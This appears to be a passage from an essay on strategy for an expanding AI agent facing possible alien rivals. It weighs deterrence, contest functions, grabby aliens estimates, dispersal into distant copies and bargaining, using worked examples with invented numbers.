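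The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every vital target, hits them all hard enough and permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and if no third civilisation is willing and able to intervene. If it is 95% sure of each of these four conditions, and they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. At 90% it is 34%. Korhonen also says that five thousand survivors whose numbers grow by 1% a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, which is still a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

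These percentages probably overstate the danger to the attacker, because the formula counts every failure as a counter-attack and, as Korhonen admits, survivors might prefer to hide. Wohlstetter also points out that deterrence is "a matter of comparative risks", so a rival that sees a 30% chance of being destroyed if it waits may accept an 18.5% chance of reprisal.

The delay in carrying out a threat also matters. If a neighbour 4.2 light-years away attacks with a beam, the earliest reply reaches it 8.4 years after it fired. A rival that discounts the future at 1% a year would still give that punishment 92% of its full weight. But it would have 8.4 years to scatter, so the threat works best against things that can't move, such as a shell around a star. An agent that converts all its matter into computers is therefore easy to threaten and has little ability to deter others.

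Between here and Andromeda, a strike and its reply would take at least 5 million years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the punishment has effectively no weight, and it keeps more than about a third of its weight only if the rate is below one part in 5 million a year. The peacetime hurdle is also much harder to clear. A revenge fleet that misread a silence once in a million years would, on average, start five wars by mistake in those 5 million years.

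Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, and *Colder Wars* predicts first strikes because attackers may be hard to identify. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb from the isotopes in its fallout, but an interstellar attacker could throw a comet taken from a third planetary system so that the victim blames the wrong neighbour. Beams are easier to trace because their light comes straight from the laser. Korhonen expects attacks to be rare, partly because a civilisation that looks weak might be bait set by a stronger one to find out who is aggressive.

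Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculates how much such unseen observers matter. In one example, an agent faces a known enemy that attacks in every period after the first, with a 99% chance of destroying the agent each time. A strike by the agent has a 90% chance of destroying the enemy. Without attacks, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each period. Over three periods, its expected survival is 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Unseen agents could reverse this by helping those who hold back or attacking those who strike. Striking is certain to remain the better choice, whatever else the agent believes about them, only if it thinks the chance that any of them will act is at most 44.5%. Over 200 periods, that limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, striking first may still be right, but that depends on the agent's other beliefs about the unseen agents.

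## Dividing resources when the rival may not exist

Dam's example assumes that the enemy exists, as do most calculations about beams, copies and reprisals. A real agent would have only a probability, $q$, that a rival exists. *Prediction* correctly argues that because $q$ can never fall to zero, more intelligence always brings some extra expected utility. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to launch copies, and it does not favour processors over ships.

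### What the chance of a rival settles

Suppose the agent spends a share $x$ of its resources on defence and the rest on whatever it really wants. It divides $x$ into computers $c$, distant copies $d$ and reserve $r$, and $S(c,d,r)$ is its chance of surviving a rival if there is one. Its expected value is then

$$(1-x)\,\bigl[\,1-q+q\,S(c,d,r)\,\bigr].$$

For any given $x$, the agent does best by making $S$ as large as possible. The division that does this is the same whether $q$, the chance of a rival, is 90% or one in a billion, because $q$ multiplies the benefit of computers and the benefit of copies by the same number. It therefore affects how much the agent should devote to defence, but not how to divide that amount between computers and copies.

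It doesn't justify unlimited spending either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 1% of resources spent on the best mix of defences cuts the chance of being destroyed by a rival by a factor of 2.7. The agent should then spend 4.6% of its resources if a rival certainly exists, 3.9% if the probability $q$ that one exists is 50%, 2.3% if $q$ is 10%, and almost nothing if $q$ is 1%. At each of these levels, extra defence would still do some good, but the same resources would do more good elsewhere.

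A squiggle maximizer can later melt its processors down and make squiggles out of them, so building them only delays its squiggle production. For such a patient agent, even a tiny probability $q$ that the rival exists could justify putting nearly everything into defence for a while, though it would still have to decide which defences to use.

Two things complicate the rule. First, copies also protect against supernovas and the agent's own mistakes, and computers also help with its ordinary goals, so when $q$ is small these side benefits may decide the division. Second, there are different kinds of rival. If $q_i$ is the chance of a rival of kind $i$, and $S_i$ the chance of surviving that kind, the agent should make $\sum_i q_i S_i$ as large as possible. The total of the $q_i$ sets the budget, and their proportions affect the division. Computers look useful against an equal neighbour, since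 going from an Earth-mass shell to all the planets would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 82% by Jones's ratio. They look nearly useless against a rival with a thousand times the computation.

The agent can also lower $q$ by looking for rivals. If $q$ starts at 10% and the agent builds telescopes that would have a 90% chance of detecting a rival if one existed, then seeing nothing lowers $q$ to 1.1%. In the example above, this reduces the right defence budget from 2.3% of the agent's resources to 0.1%, even though the agent can never be certain that it has no rival.

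### How near and how soon

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed estimate of when we might meet another civilisation. They call a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies. Their model of loud civilisations has only three parameters, and they estimate each from something we can observe.

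The first parameter describes how the appearance of civilisations speeds up over time. If life has to pass $n$ hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of passing them all by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses the timing of events in Earth's history to give a middle estimate of 6 for $n$, with 3 to 12 plausible. This makes humanity look strangely early, because most chances to pass so many steps lie in the distant future, on planets around long-lived small stars. The paper's explanation is that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that appears in empty space has to appear before then.

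They estimate how often loud civilisations arise by treating the present as a typical time for one to appear. If such civilisations expanded slowly, we would see altered regions many times wider in the sky than the full moon, whereas fast ones would already have taken over most places from which anyone could see them. Because we see no such regions, they conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. The table gives the time until our descendants would meet one in two of their scenarios.

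| Expansion speed | Hard steps ($n$) | 1% chance by | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| 0.75c | 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

If two civilisations start at the same time, each expand at half the speed of light and meet after 488 million years, they start about 490 million light-years apart (ignoring the expansion of space), nearly 200 times the distance to Andromeda.

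A quiet rival could be much closer. But on their middle estimate, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber loud ones by more than ten million to one before we should expect even one to be active in our Galaxy now, assuming each lasts a million years. A self-maintaining machine might last far longer, and then the relevant figure is the ratio needed for one to have arisen in the Galaxy at any time so far, which is more than ten thousand to one. If the true ratio were a thousand to one, the expected number of quiet civilisations in the Galaxy would be less than 0.1. Even if one existed, it could be around any of a hundred billion stars, so an alien rival around the nearest star would be extremely unlikely.

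Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, is more worried. He repeats Hanson's earlier estimate that we would meet another civilisation in about 500 million years, but also cites a calculation that the Galaxy contains around 36 civilisations able to communicate. If these were scattered at random over a disc 50,000 light-years in radius, the nearest neighbour of each would typically be about 7,000 light-years away. He thinks the chance that we are alone is almost zero because there are so many planets. If intelligent life arose on only 1% of them, he writes, there would be billions of civilisations, but nobody knows whether the fraction is 1% or one in $10^{30}$.

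Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that, given how little we know, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. The usual estimates give an average number of civilisations, which can be high even when there is a large chance that there are none. If a galaxy is equally likely to have a thousand civilisations or a thousandth of one, the average is about 500, but the chance of finding any is only about one half. The agent needs to estimate that chance, and can infer very little about it from the average.

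Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, rebuilt the model of loud civilisations and found that the probability of being alone in the observable universe ranges from under 0.1% to 95%, depending mostly on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers like us, we should be almost certain that our future will include loud civilisations. Under the self-sampling assumption, which asks how typical we are among observers of our kind, we should be about 85% confident that it won't. Cook thinks that Hanson and colleagues relied on the second assumption and should have reached the opposite conclusion, although this depends on whether planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life. In both models, contact with a loud civilisation in the next thousand years is extremely unlikely.

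Cook also points out that the stakes differ between worlds, since an agent that wants to control as much as possible may control far less where it has to fight for it. Fear of a destructive war can therefore be a reason to plan as if there were no rival. If $q$ is one half, but the agent could achieve only a tenth as much in a universe with a rival, then it should give that universe about 9% of the weight in its decisions and the one without a rival 91%.

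If the nearest rivals are hundreds of millions of light-years away, converting the last planet at home into computers hardly matters. Hanson and colleagues expect each loud civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so the resources an agent has when it meets a rival depend on how much space it has occupied by then.

### Discounting and the time conversion takes

A meeting 19 million years from now matters only to a very patient agent. If the agent discounts the future by less than one part in 19 million a year, a loss at that time keeps more than about a third of its weight. For a loss 488 million years away to keep as much, the rate has to be about 25 times lower. An agent that discounts at any rate people use for their own affairs can ignore such distant rivals completely and should worry only about ones that are already close.

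The time that conversion takes matters more when the rival is close. If an attack that would end the agent's work has a constant chance $h$ of coming in any year, and the agent discounts at a rate $r$, then a benefit that arrives after $T$ years is weighted by $e^{-(r+h)T}$, so a higher risk of attack has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

Dismantling Jupiter with the Sun's whole output stops an Earth-mass computer for 170 years and afterwards gives 4.2 times its former computing power. This is worthwhile only if

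$$4.2\,e^{-170(r+h)} > 1,$$

which requires $r+h$ to be below about 0.84% a year. An agent that thinks an attack is likelier than that would get less computation in total by taking Jupiter apart than by leaving it alone. (Using only part of the Sun's output would keep the computer running, but the work would take correspondingly longer.) So the more urgent the threat, the weaker the case for full conversion becomes, which is awkward for an argument that starts from the threat.

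With an attack rate of 1% a year, the chance that Jupiter is in use before the first attack is 18%. Smaller planets can be used much sooner, since dismantling the Earth takes only about a week of the Sun's output. A colony 4.2 light-years away would have its own complete swarm after about 73 years, and the chance that this happens before the first attack is 48%. Launching the colony delays the computers by only a tiny fraction of a second, so an agent that wants to do both should launch first.

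### Who wins a contest

To weigh a slightly better chance of winning against a better chance of surviving defeat, the agent needs a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning from the resources it commits. Economists use such formulas for lobbying, lawsuits, sport and war. The best known goes back to Gordon Tullock, who was studying how firms compete for political favours. If two sides commit $C_1$ and $C_2$, their chances of winning are in the ratio

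$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1=\frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m+C_2^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ measures how much a material advantage counts. A side with twice its opponent's resources wins 59% of the time if $m$ is ½, 67% if it is 1, 89% if it is 3 and 99.6% if it is 8. Jones's Hex players, who win two games in three with twice the computation, fit $m=1$. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions*, a survey of these formulas, that the same ratio appears if each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a suitable random factor. When $m$ is close to zero, luck decides almost everything. As $m$ grows without limit, the contest becomes an auction in which everybody pays and the highest bidder wins.

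If computation grows as the fourth root of matter, the exponent for matter is $m/4$, so a side with twice its rival's matter wins just 54% of the time when $m=1$.

The formula has an odd consequence. A side that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other side commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two efforts counts instead of their ratio:

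$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}}.$$

Here $k$ takes the place of $m$. A side that doesn't fight keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, because finding and collecting everything takes the winner effort. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes on a uniform battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Interstellar war seems much closer to the second kind. The difference form also gives the largest return to extra effort when the two sides are equal, so an agent that expects a close fight has more reason to keep adding resources than one that is far ahead or far behind.

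Neither version allows a stalemate, which may be the likeliest result of an interstellar war. Jia and colleagues describe a version that does:

$$p_1=\frac{C_1}{s+C_1+C_2}.$$

The larger the constant $s$, the more often nobody wins. Suppose both sides commit 100 units of resources and $s$ is 800, so that each wins 10% of the time and 80% of wars end in a draw. If one side commits 1% less, its rival's chance of winning rises from 10% to 10.01%. A defender that only wants to survive loses almost nothing by holding back, since it survives a draw.

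### Ten copies for one per cent

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two agents have equal resources, and the rival converts all of its resources into computers. Tullock's formula gives each agent's chance of winning the war. Computation is assumed to be proportional to resources, which is the assumption most favourable to conversion. If the first agent also converts everything, it wins half the time, and if it loses, nothing of it survives.

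Suppose it spends 1% of its resources on ten distant copies instead. After a defeat at home, there is a 50% chance that some shared cause, such as a flaw in their common software, destroys all ten. Otherwise, each copy independently has a 50% chance of being destroyed, so the chance of losing all ten is one in 1,024. The chance that at least one copy survives a defeat at home is therefore just under 50%.

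With $m=1$, the agent's chance of winning is $0.99/1.99$, or 49.7%. It has a further 25% chance of losing but leaving a surviving copy. Its chance of winning has fallen by a quarter of a percentage point, but the chance that it or a copy survives has risen from 50% to 75%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the value of a surviving remnant compared with a victory. The last column of the table gives the agent's break-even value.

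| Exponent $m$ | Chance of winning with 99% of resources | Chance that something survives | Remnant must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 75% | 1% of a victory |
| 4 | 49.0% | 74% | 4% |
| 8 | 48.0% | 74% | 8% |
| 100 | 27% | 63% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | More than a victory |

Giving up a small share $x$ against an equal opponent lowers the chance of winning by about $mx/4$ and yields a remnant about a quarter of the time, so the remnant's break-even value is about $mx$.

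The value of a remnant depends on the agent's goal. If the agent wants to exist for as long as possible, a copy that can rebuild elsewhere is worth nearly as much as a victory. If it wants to fill the universe with something, the copy is worth the share of the universe it can still reach before the winner does. If it wants to protect the people of one planet, a copy that outlives them may be worth nothing.

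In this example, only a small share of resources should go to copies. If each copy takes 0.1% of resources and $m=1$, the best number is three when a remnant is worth 1% of a victory, six when it is worth 10% and ten when it is worth as much as a victory. By then, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which more copies can't remove. So even an agent that cares only about survival should put 99% of its resources into computers here. The result favours computation so strongly partly because the example leaves out armour, telescopes and fuel, all of which would compete with the last processors for resources.

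The figure of 1% for the matter used in dispersal is also far too high. By the earlier estimate, a million colony ships would take about four parts in $10^{14}$ of the matter available for building. If dispersal used only that much and gave the same chance of survival, the agent would gain from it even if $m$ were a million and a remnant were worth only a millionth of a victory.

### When full conversion still wins

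Conversion is the better choice if the contest has a sharp threshold. This could happen if the side with more computation always finds the decisive weapon, or if winning requires one calculation that takes every processor a side has. The last row of the table shows how bad it would then be to hold anything back.

But a threshold helps only an agent that knows roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose the side with more computation always wins, and the agent knows only that its rival has between half and twice its own resources, with the logarithm uniformly distributed over that range. Giving up 1% then changes the result only if the rival has between 99% and 100% of the agent's original resources, which has a 0.7% chance. The break-even value of a remnant drops from more than the value of a victory to about 3% of it. Across light-years, an agent will rarely know a rival's resources to within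 a factor of two, so in practice its estimated chance of winning should change gradually with its computation, even if the true threshold is sharp.

Copies are also useless if the enemy is certain to find them. If they take 1% of resources and $m=1$, and a remnant is worth as much as a victory, copies are worth making until the chance of losing all of them together reaches about 99.5%. If a remnant is worth a tenth as much, the limit is about 95%.

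Captured copies are a bigger worry. Suppose a remnant is worth 10% of a victory, so the ten copies add a net value of about 2.3 percentage points. If the rival also has a 10% chance of capturing one before the war, and what it learns would halve the agent's chance of winning, the expected loss is slightly larger than the gain. The agent should then build no copies, or only ones that know very little.

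Some agents get nothing from a surviving remnant of their machines. An agent that needs one huge machine to finish a single calculation may have no use for a remnant, because the survivors would have to start the calculation again. An agent whose goal has a deadline soon after the war may have no use for one either.

None of these cases quite justifies converting all matter into computers, because each removes the reason for copies but not the reasons for shielding, spare fuel or weapons. Full conversion would make sense only if the enemy's strength depended on computation alone, as in a war fought entirely through messages and software.

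### Whether conversion provokes an attack

So far the chance of an attack hasn't depended on what the agent does, but Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that it might. Perhaps life capable of making itself known across interstellar distances has evolved in many places, but selection on a cosmic scale tends to destroy species that advertise themselves conspicuously. Even if no such selection occurs, an intelligent species might reasonably fear it and prefer to be discreet. A star surrounded by computers would be very conspicuous, so building them could make an attack more likely.

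Naudé gives a version of this argument based on game theory, known as the dark forest after a novel by Cixin Liu. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly become strong. In his example, the Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal, and a civilisation around the nearest star can answer, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys the Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a possible enemy. The other civilisation would therefore strike, so the Earth should not broadcast.

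The conclusion assumes that a strike always works and has no downside for the attacker. Suppose instead that it fails with probability $f$, that failure destroys the attacker, and that success is worth $g$ times as much to the attacker as its own survival. The attacker should then strike only if $(1-f)\,g > f$. If $g$ is 0.1, because the target has a 10% chance of destroying it some day, a 9.1% chance of failure makes the attack a mistake. A victim with well-hidden copies could easily pose that much danger, though this deters only an attacker that knows about the copies. Naudé himself notes that an attacker would hesitate for fear of revealing its own position.

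The agent can compare the two effects of conversion directly. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack and $p$ the chance of surviving it, and let conversion raise them to $a'$ and $p'$. Conversion makes the agent safer only if

$$\frac{a'}{a} < \frac{1-p}{1-p'}.$$

Against an equal rival, moving from an Earth-mass shell to all the planets cuts the chance of defeat from 50% to 18%. The agent would gain even if this made an attack 2.7 times as likely. Against a rival with a thousand times its computation, the same step cuts the chance of defeat only from 99.9% to 99.5%, so raising the chance of an attack by less than half a percent would cancel the benefit. Provocation therefore matters most when the watchers are strong, and such watchers also have good telescopes.

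Most of the provocation, however, comes from the first shell. A shell made from the Moon radiates as much heat as one made from all the planets, since both re-emit all the star's energy. Converting the remaining planets mainly shifts that heat to longer wavelengths, so it reveals little more about an agent that has already covered its star. Dormant copies are less visible than colonies that build their own swarms, which are as conspicuous as the original.

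Naudé doesn't resolve this tension. He recommends building advanced AI and growing the economy quickly so that humanity can defend itself, but he also approvingly quotes advice to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation. Very fast expansion may resolve the tension by leaving a rival little time to respond, although it would look exactly like an attack. News of an expansion at 0.9c reaches a place 100 light-years away only 11 years before the expansion itself.

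### Whether bargaining beats both

If two equal agents both convert all their matter into computers, each still wins half the time, so neither gains an advantage. In the worked example, if both held back 1% for copies, each would have the same chance of winning as before and would be more likely to survive.

Tullock's formula shows how large the waste can be. If both sides compete for a prize worth $V$ and choose their spending freely, each spends $mV/4$ (for $m$ up to 2). With $m=1$, together they spend half the prize's value, and each expects a net gain of only a quarter of it. If they split the prize evenly without a contest, each would get half.

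According to the 2023 post, such deals can't last between AIs, since neither has a skill that the other couldn't acquire. But a deal can be worthwhile even if their skills are the same, because it avoids the losses of war. Suppose that two equal sides fight over everything both own, and that each would suffer losses worth 20% of the total. Each expects 30% from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30%. The political scientist James Fearon set out this reasoning in 1995, along with the main reasons wars happen anyway: each side may have secrets about its strength, and neither may be able to promise credibly not to exploit a future advantage.

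The second of these reasons is the main support for the post's claim. Suppose one side is growing more slowly, so its chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 10%, and war costs each side 20% of the total. If it fights now, it expects 30% of the total. If it waits, fighting will be worth less than nothing to it, and its rival could then demand nearly everything. It should therefore attack now, unless the rival can commit to not making that demand. This seems a fair description of AIs that share a planet. But if war cost each side 60% of the total, because the attack had to cross light-years and overcome a prepared defence, fighting now would also be worth less than nothing. The faster-growing side would later expect only 30% from a war, so the slower side could keep up to 70% in peace.

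Hirshleifer reached a similar result from the contest functions. Under the ratio formula, peace is never stable, because when neither side has armed, the slightest effort by one raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%. Under the difference formula, peace is stable as long as $kV$ is at most 4. With $k=0.04$ and a prize of 100, neither side gains by arming against a peaceful opponent. With a prize of 200, a side does best by spending 44 against an opponent that spends nothing, so peace breaks down. The post in effect assumes the ratio formula with a very large $m$, under which whoever is slightly ahead almost always wins everything. Refuges and poor information make the difference formula more suitable, and dispersal creates refuges. Putting everything into one shell eliminates them by gathering the whole prize where the rival can find it.

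His model also covers unequal motives. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, again with $k=0.04$, the keener side spends about 66 and the other does best by not fighting. The keener side then takes 93% and the other keeps nearly 7%. An agent with one planetary system, facing a rival that badly wants that system, might do better to offer most of it than to turn all of it into processors. That works only if the rival leaves the agent something, which a rival that wants the agent dead won't do.

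Agents might even gain from each other's existence. Cook models trade between expanding civilisations, in which each does favours that are easy for it and valuable to the other, and finds that large enough gains could make some agents plan on having neighbours. Naudé reports the suggestion that superintelligences may prefer to collaborate, or to avoid each other, because they didn't evolve our habit of seeing strangers as threats, but nobody has evidence either way.

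Bargaining can't replace preparation, because an agent can't negotiate with a rival it hasn't found, and broadcasting an offer would reveal the agent's location. Even after contact, light delay makes every exchange slow, and neither side can easily check what the other has hidden. Simple rules that need no discussion are more promising. Hanson and colleagues mention that expanding civilisations might keep peaceful borders where they meet, and each side could follow such a rule just by watching the other's frontier. An agent relying on such a rule would need observers and defences along the whole border.
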